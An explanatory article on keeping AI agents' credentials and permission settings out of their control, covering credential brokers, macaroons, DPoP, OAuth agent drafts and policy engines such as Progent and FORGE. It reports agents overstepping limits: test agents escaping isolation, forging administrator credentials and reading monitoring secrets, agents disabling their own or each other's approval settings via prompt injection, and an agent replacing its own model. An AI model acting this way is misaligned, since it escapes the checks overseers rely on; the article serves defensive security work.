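Only the first row shows a security benefit, and a plain vault that kept the key from the agent, with no limits on paths or request bodies, would probably score the same. CapSeal's main contribution is to limit what an agent can do with a key it doesn't have, which the tests of unauthorised use were meant to measure. But the baselines had no unauthorised use or SSH leakage either, so the tests cannot show that CapSeal prevents them. With this many trials, an observed rate of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

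The scripted attacks on the baselines may have failed because the model refused, the target server rejected the request, or the prompts were weak. A better test would start with attacks that succeed when the agent has the key, then run them through the broker. It would also include harmful requests within the permitted scope, since a hijacked agent would be most likely to use those.

The speed measurements are more convincing. Over 500 trials for each protocol, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. The HTTP time almost doubled, from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, but only because the test server was on the same machine. A request to a real bank takes far longer, so nobody would notice the difference. The SSH figure excludes connection setup, and neither figure includes the wait for a person's approval, which would be by far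 the longest delay in practice.

### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

An agent cannot forge a CapSeal handle because the broker has a record of every handle it issued. This works well when one broker handles every request. If an agent presents its token directly to a service elsewhere, it is often more convenient to put the limits in the token itself, in a form the agent cannot edit.

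A macaroon is a token built for this purpose. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2014) describes how to build one from HMAC, a standard function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. A macaroon uses each code as the key for computing the next one.

Suppose the bank supports macaroons and keeps a secret root key, K. It issues a macaroon to the company's payment service, which runs outside the agent's environment. The service adds three restrictions, called caveats, and then passes the macaroon to the agent.

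| Who adds the text | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Identifier 8841 | s0 = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| Payment service | Recipient is one of these 40 accounts | s1 = HMAC(s0, first caveat) |
| Payment service | Amount is at most 5,000 euros | s2 = HMAC(s1, second caveat) |
| Payment service | Time is before 17:00 today | s3 = HMAC(s2, third caveat) |

The agent receives the identifier, the three caveats and the last signature, s3. When it requests a payment, the bank uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s3. It then checks that every caveat is true of this payment.

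The agent can add a caveat without contacting the bank. To limit a helper agent to paying one invoice, it adds "invoice 1207 only" and computes s4 = HMAC(s3, fourth caveat). But it cannot remove the time limit, because a macaroon without it would need the signature s2, which the agent cannot compute from s3. If the agent changes 5,000 to 50,000, the signature no longer matches the one the bank recomputes. Adding a new caveat that allows 50,000 does not raise the limit either, because all the caveats must hold.

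This protection works only if the agent has never had access to a less restricted version of the token. If s2 appears in a log the agent can read, the agent can build a macaroon without the time limit. The payment service must therefore add the caveats before the token enters the agent's environment. Caveats that the agent adds itself limit only the programs it passes the token to.

Macaroons can also require an approval that the agent cannot forge. For invoices above 5,000 euros, the payment service could issue a separate macaroon with a third-party caveat, a condition that another server must confirm. The service creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the company's approval server and one for the bank. Once the finance manager agrees, the approval server uses its copy to sign a second macaroon as proof. The agent sends both macaroons to the bank, which uses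 its own copy of the key to check the proof.

The agent can carry proof of the manager's consent but cannot create it. Birgisson and colleagues also tie each proof to the macaroon it came with, so that a dishonest party that receives it cannot reuse it elsewhere. The condition must still name the invoice, payee and amount, or the agent could use the manager's consent to one payment for another.

Macaroons take so little computation that one can be issued for a single task. In the team's Python version, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and checking a macaroon took about 96. A design based on public-key cryptography would need a new key pair for each delegation, and generating one RSA key pair took about 54,000 microseconds on their server.

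The drawback of this speed is that the key that checks macaroons can also create them, so every server that checks them can forge them. The bank therefore cannot share that key with an outside company that wants to check macaroons too. The bank must also refuse any payment whose macaroon contains a caveat it does not understand. A macaroon is still a bearer credential, so a thief who obtains it before 17:00 can make the same payments as the agent.

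### Binding a token to its sender

An OAuth extension called DPoP makes a stolen token useless without a second secret, a private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) specify it in the internet standards document RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client, meaning the program that uses the token, generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends a new proof, signed with the private key, that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server receiving the request checks all of these and can remember the identifiers to detect a reused proof.

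A hijacked agent can leak both the token and the private key if its sandbox contains them, so the private key belongs in a broker or in storage that doesn't allow copying. Even then, according to Fett and colleagues, malicious code running inside the client can request signatures and use the token through the client. They see no feasible defence at this level and treat the problem as out of scope. They are writing about hostile code in a web page, but a hijacked agent with access to a signing function can do the same.

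Such code could also prepare proofs with future dates and send them out for later use with the token. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent value that the server chose. The proof does not cover the body of the request, so something else, such as a caveat or a broker, has to check the amount and recipient of a payment.

A short lifetime also makes a stolen token less useful, because the thief can use it only until it expires. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that macaroons could last only seconds. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to steal anything, and it can make a payment in a second. Many OAuth clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. If the agent can read the refresh token, the short lifetime of the access token achieves very little.

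### Naming the agent in an OAuth token

With an ordinary OAuth token, the bank may not be able to tell whether a request came from the finance manager or the manager's agent, so it cannot give the agent a lower limit than the manager's. OAuth's Token Exchange standard has a field, "act", that names the party acting for someone else. But *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says existing specifications give no consistent way to describe such a relationship, and proposes one.

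Several other proposals address parts of the same problem. Like McGuinness's, they are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them.

- Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, add the agent to the consent step. The request for consent names a particular agent, so the user agrees to that agent as well as to the application. The agent then has to prove its identity before the authorisation server issues the token. This draft expired in February 2026.
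- Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes tokens that name both the agent and the person it acts for, so that later services in a chain know about both.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine existing extensions to include evidence of the user's consent and delegation from one agent to another.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the draft that has made the most progress, describes how agents can use OAuth and existing standards for identifying programs, without defining a new protocol. Its authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. It is still a draft, so the invoice company cannot assume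 that its bank supports any of this.

If the bank did support it, the company could let the finance manager pay 50,000 euros and the manager's agent only 5,000, and the bank would enforce both limits. The bank's records would also show which payments the agent had made. But a hijacked agent's requests would still carry the correct names, because it is the same agent the manager approved. In the mailing-list discussion of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, Bu (2026) therefore favours having a separate component use the credential. That component would still enforce a narrower policy even if an injected instruction confused the agent's planning. CapSeal's broker is such a component.

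### When the agent finds the signing key

Anyone who has the key used to sign tokens, such as a macaroon's root key or an OAuth server's signing key, can create a token with whatever permissions they like. The receiving service can't tell that token from a genuine one. Cancelling it doesn't help much, because the holder of the key can make another.

Agents forged a credential at OpenAI in July 2026, during tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company ran the tests with its production safeguards off, in an environment designed to isolate the agents from the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store, where they could read it without logging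 in. The later agents used it to create an administrator credential, which was accepted by the company's package server, the machine that supplies software to the test environment. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to maintain a hidden foothold on the server, because they could create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted.

A week earlier, agents had similarly used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account.

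Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Exposing those credentials could have put the monitoring at risk.

An ordinary office agent is much less likely to behave like this. The models in these tests were trying to break into systems because that was their task, although OpenAI had not intended them to attack its own infrastructure or anyone else's. When the company later repeated such tests with the instructions and harness it uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But the key material was in the shared store regardless of the agents' instructions, and a human intruder could have used it too.

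The incident also weakens an assumption behind CapSeal, because on the same day agents gained root access to a machine underneath their test environment, a situation that Jin and colleagues put out of scope. A broker on that machine could not have protected its keys. For agents this skilled, the broker and the signing key should be on a separate machine. A hardware module that signs tokens without releasing the key further protects the key from being copied. But anyone who can ask the module to sign an administrator token can still obtain one, so the service that controls the module has to check each token before the module signs it.

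OpenAI had already removed a shared credential from new test workloads in early July, after agents compromised the same package server. After the alert on 19 July, it stopped the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. It also began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage, and eventually removed the package server from the test environment. Such a rebuild invalidates forged credentials only if it also replaces the signing key.

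OpenAI designed its longer-term changes on the assumption that some part of the environment will fail again. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services this code can still reach, and developing tools that use its models to test its defences regularly. It has added controls to prevent a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary.

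## Protecting permission settings from the agent they govern

OpenAI added its controls after agents had attacked its infrastructure, but developers face the same problem in ordinary work. A coding agent works in a project folder, which often contains the file that specifies which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. An agent that can edit everything in the folder can also edit that file, just as the invoice agent could add a supplier to the spreadsheet.

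Teams store settings with a project's code so that everyone who copies the project gets the same formatter, test commands and tools. The risk was modest when only people edited these files, but an agent edits them too, and it reads bug reports and web pages by strangers while it works.

In these failures, the agent needs only permission to edit a settings file. The editor or harness applies the agent's changes before anyone has checked them, and those changes may switch off approval for later actions. Some settings also name a program for the editor to start, so the agent can change them to run code without requesting a command.

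### GitHub Copilot and Roo Code

GitHub Copilot is a coding agent that runs in Microsoft's editors, Visual Studio and VS Code. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison (2025) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a prompt injection to make Copilot turn off user approvals in its own settings file. Microsoft published its record of the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 12 August 2025 as *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The record credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, and lists no known attacks.

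GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that Copilot's agent saved each edit to the file before VS Code showed it to the user with buttons to keep or undo it. The "keep" button did nothing, and VS Code could load new settings before the user had looked at them. The designers had chosen immediate saving so that the agent could work through several files step by step.

Microsoft fixed Visual Studio 2022 in version 17.14.12. GitHub describes two fixes for VS Code. The first stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace (the folder the user has opened), including the user's personal settings. But a workspace can have its own settings, so the second requires the user to confirm edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files.

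Roo Code, another agent for VS Code, had a similar flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025), a July entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that users who let the agent write files without asking also let it change the editor's settings files. An attacker who could influence the agent's input could therefore make the editor run code. Version 3.22.6 fixed the flaw.

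### Agents that change each other's settings

By September 2025, according to Willison, sensibly designed agents could no longer modify their own settings. Rehberger then showed that this protection can fail when two agents, such as Copilot and Claude Code, work on the same computer. An injected instruction can make one agent loosen the other's restrictions, and the second agent can then loosen the first's. Rehberger calls this cross-agent privilege escalation and considered it feasible with the tools and default settings of the time.

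*Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) reports experiments with the same technique, which still worked in March 2026 even as agents got better at protecting themselves. This is not surprising, because the makers of an agent know which files control their own product but can't easily keep track of the files that control other agents. The operating system usually treats both agents as the same user, with the same right to edit that user's files.

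### Claude Code and the trust prompt

An attacker can also write the settings before the agent starts. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file defined a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read this file during start-up, so the hook ran before the trust prompt appeared.

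Anthropic does not number the three reports, but two public records fit its description. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from October, describes a bug in Claude Code's trust dialog, fixed in version 1.0.111, that let a project's code run before the user accepted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), from January, describes a bug that let a project's settings change where Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code sent some of these requests before showing the trust prompt, and they could include the user's API key. Protecting the file that held the key would not have helped, because the harness had legitimate access to the key and the project's settings controlled where it was sent.

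Anthropic fixed each problem by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust prompt before it parses or runs anything in the project's configuration.

### An agent that replaced its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the security company Irregular, describes an agent that changed something more basic than its settings, with no attacker involved. The researchers hosted two copies of an open-weights model (a model whose parameters anyone can download and alter). One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that translated plain English into a query language the researchers had invented. Both copies loaded from the same stored file.

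The application answered none of the test queries correctly, as expected with an invented language. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it on new examples, and installed the result. This replaced the model used by the application and by every future run of the agent.

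The researchers had given the agent the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model, and had not forbidden it to use them. The experiment therefore shows an agent using a power that nobody had thought to withhold, not breaking a rule. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the project suggested it, though they completed the whole update less reliably.

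Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could also absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. In another demonstration, an agent's update removed a refusal that the model had learned in training. Refusals are already a weak limit, but this update removed one for every service that used the shared model. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may modify the model at all, and who tests and approves the result before anyone uses it.

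The difference between an attack and an unprompted change matters when choosing defences:

| Case | What started it | What changed | Would a perfect filter for injected instructions have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and Roo Code | An outsider's text in the agent's input | The agent edited a settings file | Yes |
| Two agents on one computer | An outsider's text in one agent's input | One agent edited the other's settings | Yes |
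| Claude Code's trust prompt | A hostile project | The harness loaded the project's settings | No, because the harness did this without consulting the model |
| Irregular's experiment | An ordinary repair task | The agent replaced its own model | No, because there was no hostile text |

Researchers found the attacks in the first three rows, and the public records of these attacks are not evidence that criminals were using them. Agents have changed permission settings unprompted in real work, though very rarely. For instance, Anthropic monitored Claude Fable 5.1 and found it starting subordinate agents with their permission checks switched off.

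### Moving settings out of the writable area

The most direct fix is to keep the settings where the agent cannot write, which works against both an attacker and an overeager model. However, it is difficult to find all the files that count as settings. After its July fix, Roo Code protected the folder where VS Code keeps a project's settings, but not another type of workspace file that can hold the same settings. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58372* (2025), an agent with automatic write approval could therefore still add a task that the editor ran when the user next opened the workspace. Version 3.26.0 fixed this in September. Anyone who keeps a list of protected files has to update it whenever a tool on the machine starts reading settings from a new file.

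The check on the list can fail too. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-41109 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, from May 2026, describes a flaw in the safeguard that decides which files Copilot may change without the user's approval. Before version 1.119.1 of VS Code, an attacker could bypass this safeguard and change protected files without the user's knowledge. In August, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* reported that Copilot could write outside the workspace if the user had turned on automatic approval of edits. For those users, the flaw undid the first of the two repairs GitHub had described. Microsoft fixed it in version 1.132.1 of the Copilot extension. The company knew of no attacks using either flaw.

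These repairs are fragile partly because the editor enforces them itself. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that the editor's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools run outside this sandbox and rely on VS Code's own permission checks, so if a check has a bug, the operating system will not stop the write. According to the security guidance for VS Code, the confirmation for sensitive files covers supported edits but may not prevent changes by commands and other tools, and automatic approval modes can bypass it.

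Claude Cowork avoids part of this problem by making only selected folders visible inside its virtual machine. It can attach each folder as read-only, writable, or writable with deletion blocked. Anthropic warns that the software must still resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before checking whether a path is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside an approved folder can lead outside it.

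### Settings that only an administrator can change

A company can also set rules centrally, so that neither a project nor the user can override them. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes how an organisation can block certain permission levels for Copilot, or require the sandbox and prevent users from turning it off. A hostile project can't undo these restrictions by including a settings file. For Cowork, Anthropic lets administrators list the folders that users may attach.

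Such a rule works only in software that enforces it. VS Code can also run the Claude and Codex agents, which cannot enforce Copilot's managed controls. VS Code therefore disables both agents when those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. This default is sensible, but a company that makes an exception has an agent that the controls don't restrict next to one that they do, which is the arrangement Rehberger exploited.

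A rule may also do less than its name suggests. An administrator can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, but in a Copilot session this does not always mean that a person confirms each call. Similarly, a user can require approval for a particular terminal command, but according to VS Code's documentation, Copilot's software may approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks that rule, so no prompt appears. An administrator therefore has to test what the agent can do. VS Code has a command that displays the sandbox restrictions in force.

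Central rules are little help to people who administer their own computers, because an agent that can gain administrator rights there can also change the central settings.

### Waiting for the user's consent

Waiting to load a project's configuration until the user agrees works only if the harness performs each step in the right order. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same computer with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

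OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), a March entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.53 that let a hostile project influence whether the user saw the trust prompt. Claude Code determined which permission mode was in force before deciding whether to show the prompt, and it read the mode from several settings files, including the project's own.

Even when the prompt appears on time, accepting it allows a lot at once. Trusting a workspace in VS Code also lets MCP servers listed in the project start without a separate prompt. Even if the user reads the project's files carefully before trusting it, a colleague can change them later. Refusing is not very practical either, because an untrusted workspace opens in a restricted mode that disables agents. A developer who only wants an agent's help to inspect a suspicious project has to trust it first.

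### Keeping agents apart

Separate containers or virtual machines can stop one agent from reaching another's settings. In response to Rehberger's attack, Willison resolved to routinely run coding agents in a locked-down container. But if two agents in separate containers can write to the same project folder, each can still edit the settings that the other reads from it.

A Git worktree is a second working copy of a project, which lets two agents write code without overwriting each other's changes. Developers can easily mistake it for this kind of isolation, but it does not limit access to the rest of the machine, according to the guidance for VS Code. Copilot sessions in a worktree always run at the permission level that allows every tool call without asking, according to VS Code, so they have fewer checks than an ordinary session in its default mode.

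### What a person's approval is worth

Many of these repairs rely on the user to decide whether to trust a folder or approve an edit. Claude Code originally relied almost entirely on such decisions. It could read files without asking, but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts, and reports that within weeks of the launch they were paying less attention to each one.

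If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful user would also have approved nearly all of them, so the 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. A company could measure attention better by inserting fake requests that users ought to refuse, but that do no harm if approved, and counting how often users approve them. Still, people probably don't read the fiftieth prompt of the day as closely as the first, and a request to change a settings file looks much like the others.

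Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's controls. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within the workspace but has no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%, though that figure does not measure security. The sandbox's limits apply whether or not the user is paying attention, but they do not by themselves protect a settings file in the workspace, because the agent can write there.

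Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the overall direction. Anthropic considers watching the overall direction fallible too, because mistakes get harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands or work in groups.

A user can also change the rules when approving a command. In a Copilot session, the user can allow a command once or always, and choosing "always" creates a permission that remains after a restart. If the user accepts a suggested command prefix, the permission also covers that command with other arguments. In local sessions, VS Code saves these permissions for terminal commands in the user's own settings and does not copy workspace settings to the process that runs the agent. A downloaded project therefore can't bring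 its own list of pre-approved commands.

### Who can make an exception

A privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides, for each command, whether to enforce the sandbox's restrictions. This is useful when a legitimate command needs more access, but Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or a click from a tired user, can also get the process to run a command outside the sandbox.

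The first version of Claude Cowork had no such process. The harness ran inside the virtual machine with the agent's code, as an ordinary Linux user. No component outside could grant an exception, so neither an injected prompt nor a careless user could cause one. The user could still choose which folder to share, but could not allow an individual command to run outside the virtual machine. Anthropic chose this design because Cowork is for office workers, and the company does not expect them to judge whether a shell command is safe.

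Anthropic gave up this arrangement when it moved the harness to the host so that Claude could still help the user if the virtual machine failed to start. It judged that this weakened security only minimally because the agent's code stayed inside the virtual machine.

That judgement is reasonable for the code. If an injected instruction makes the harness run a harmful command, the command still runs inside the virtual machine. But a process outside the boundary once again acts on the model's requests, so the boundary now depends partly on which tools that process offers. The local MCP servers now run on the host too, because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it updated, and sometimes needed to reach databases or other programs on the host. An agent connected to such a server can act outside the virtual machine with whatever access the server has. Anyone reviewing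 Cowork should therefore check the list of local servers as carefully as the virtual machine.

Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine. Two operate outside its operating system and would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside. The other four are weaker because they depend on that operating system.

Strong isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which looks for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to it as a single process whose internal activity it can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not live monitoring. If an agent tampers with a settings file inside the virtual machine, the company's security team may not find out until someone reads the logs.

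## Deciding who writes the rules for each tool call

The invoice company can keep its supplier list on a server that the agent cannot write to, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list. If a language model drafts the rules for each task, a model is again deciding what the agent may do, even though ordinary code enforces those rules. If that model has read an email from a stranger, the stranger may have influenced the rules.

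The published designs differ in who drafts the rules, what the drafter has read, and whether the rules can change after the agent starts work.

| Design | Who drafts the rules | What the drafter reads | Changes during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | A developer or administrator | The company's requirements | None |
| Conseca | A model | The user's request, tool documentation and data the developer trusts | None |
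| Progent | A model, within any handwritten rules | The request at first, later the results of tool calls | Possible after every tool call |
| FORGE | A person, or a model that translates a written policy | The company's requirements | None |

### Handwritten rules and their limits

The invoice agent has one job, and its main rules fit on two lines, so the company can easily write them by hand.

Handwritten rules work less well for a general assistant. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) points out that deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong in other circumstances. A fixed rule on deletion will therefore be too strict for some requests or too loose for others, and nobody can write a separate rule for every request in advance.

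They tested this with 20 office tasks on a Linux computer, using an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. With a fixed policy that forbade all changes, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. With a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, it completed an average of 12.2, but it could also obey an email telling it to forward security reports when the user had asked for something else. These two policies are extremes, and the experiment did not include a fixed policy written carefully for these tools, which might have done much better.

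### Conseca drafts rules from the user's request

Tsai and Bagdasarian at Google propose having a model write a new policy for each request before the agent reads anything untrusted. In their prototype, Conseca, the model receives the request, the tool documentation and "trusted context" that the developer selects. For each tool function, the model decides whether the agent may use it, sets a condition on the arguments, and gives a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy. An email the agent opens later may mislead it but cannot change the policy.

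In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send messages from Alice to work.com addresses if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids deletion.

This example also shows how a drafted rule can be wrong. The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the condition accepts any address that contains the company's domain, even one whose domain only begins with "work.com" and belongs to someone else. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that reasons and conditions match. A developer can also ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts.

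Choosing which context to trust also creates risk. The prototype trusts email addresses and the names of files and folders. If the invoice agent saved attachments under their original names, strangers who sent attachments would be writing part of the policy model's input through the file names.

With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the loose fixed policy. The agent refused to forward the security reports except when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. That test used a single planted email, so it demonstrates the idea but provides little evidence of how often Conseca would stop an attack.

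Keeping untrusted text away from the policy model also prevents it from anticipating actions that depend on that text. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The same problem arises with the invoice agent, because the account number and amount are in a document from outside the company.

### The invoice limits as Progent rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the rules as the agent finds out more. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each with four parts:

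- an effect, either "allow" or "forbid"
- the name of a tool
- conditions on the tool's arguments
- a fallback, which determines what happens when the rule blocks a call.

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, match text patterns, and combine other conditions with "and", "or" and "not". In plain notation, the invoice company's limits could look like this:

```
forbid pay when account is not in approved_accounts
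    fallback: return "This account is not on the supplier list"

forbid pay when amount > 5000
    fallback: ask the finance manager

allow pay when account is in approved_accounts and amount <= 5000
```

When the agent requests a payment, Progent selects the rules for the payment tool and tries the "forbid" rules first. The first rule whose conditions are all true decides the outcome. A payment of 1,200 euros to a listed account matches neither "forbid" rule, so the "allow" rule lets it through. A payment of 6,000 euros to the same account goes to the finance manager. If the agent tries to change a supplier's details, no rule applies, so Progent refuses the call by default.

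A fallback can stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or return a message in place of the tool's result. Progent normally returns a message that explains the refusal, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original task. The agent can then continue with the legitimate work.

Progent's rules check only the arguments of the current call. Ten payments of 4,900 euros to a listed supplier would all pass, because no rule adds them up.

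### How Progent updates its rules

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from a particular supplier. The request does not contain the account number, so a model that drafts rules from the request alone must either allow payments to too many accounts or block the one the user wants. Progent handles this by updating the policy:

1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes the first policy.
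2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
3. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and the current policy and drafts a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse.
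5. If there is no such call, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

Progent accepts a new policy without approval only if the current policy already allows every call the new one would allow. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

The third step is sensitive because the model writes the rules after reading text that an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool result may lead the model to relax its constraints. The solver detects any such relaxation, however persuasive the text was. A setting called the approver then determines whether Progent blocks it. The approver can refuse all relaxations, accept all of them, apply a separate rule to each tool, or ask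 a person.

The solver cannot determine whether a narrower policy is the right one. If the first policy allowed payments to any account, a forged invoice could lead the model to allow payments only to the attacker's account. Progent would apply this change automatically. The formal guarantee would hold because the first policy already allowed that payment, but the attacker would still receive the money.

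A company can reduce this risk with handwritten rules, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. Progent checks these first and consults the model's rules only if no generic rule applies. If the company wrote only the "allow" rule above, a payment of 50,000 euros would match no generic rule, and a rule drafted by the model could permit it. Shi and colleagues' claim that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one is therefore true, under their published procedure, only of calls that the generic policy explicitly forbids.

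If a generic "allow" rule matches a call, Progent permits the call without consulting the model's rules, so a stricter rule for the current task would have no effect. The invoice company should therefore make its two "forbid" rules generic and omit the "allow" rule. The model could then decide which payments to allow for the task, but only from those the company doesn't forbid.

### What Progent's results measure

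*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel booking, banking and workplace messaging. It pairs these tasks with instructions planted in material the agent reads, such as an order to send as much money as possible to an attacker. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

The other benchmark Shi and colleagues used is *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It covers ten settings, including finance and autonomous driving, and has more than 400 tools. Some of the tools belong to the attacker, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses them.

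Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the agent and to write rules for Progent. On AgentDojo, handwritten rules allowed harmless read-only tools, and the model wrote the rest. On ASB, the model wrote all the rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB.

In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore never blocked anything, and the main results show how well GPT-4o drafts rules, not how much monotonic confinement helps. Shi and colleagues also tried other settings on AgentDojo:

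- Keeping the first policy for the whole task gave an attack success rate of 2.5%.
- Applying updates but refusing all expansions gave the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings.
- Having a person review the first policy and every expansion reduced the rate to zero. This assumed a reviewer who would always notice a malicious recipient.

Only 6% of updates were expansions. That is encouraging, since people stop reading approval prompts when they get too many.

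Handwritten rules also reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero, but this is a modest achievement because a list of known tools is enough to exclude the attacker's. When the model wrote the rules, most failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could identify these attack tools without knowing which tools to trust.

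They also planted text designed to make the policy model widen the rules, and attack success rose only slightly.

According to Shi and colleagues, Progent had little effect on the number of tasks the agent completed. Figures in *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a competing system, support this. A GPT-4o agent using an earlier version of Progent completed 76.3% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks and 61.2% under attack. In a separate study, a GPT-4o agent with no defence completed 79.0% without attacks, so Progent seems to lower the completion rate by a few percentage points, although the two set-ups may differ.

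Performance can drop much more with a weaker model. When Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test of Progent, with a small open-weights model as both agent and rule writer, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Current models probably write better rules than either that model or GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

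### Logical policies in FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system in which the policy is fixed before the agent starts. FORGE uses Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. It records messages, tool calls and results, and tracks which of them could have influenced others. It checks the policy against this record just before an action takes effect.

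A FORGE rule can therefore depend on earlier events. The invoice company could deny any payment above 5,000 euros unless the record contains the finance manager's approval of that invoice. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence. If no rule applies, the company's chosen default applies.

A person can write the Datalog directly, or a model can translate it from a policy written in English. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a translation may omit or distort a requirement, so before deployment they check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. This is a safer use of a model than Progent's updates, because the model translates the company's own document and a person has time to correct the result.

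Fixed rules worked well in jobs with detailed written policies. Palumbo and colleagues translated the policies for simulated airline and retail customer service into fixed rules, then tested agents based on three models. With FORGE enforcing the rules, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, although one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on the airline tasks. When FORGE refused an action, it returned the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake.

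In a system that investigates drug side effects, agents without FORGE made 40 unauthorised queries to a US government database over 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

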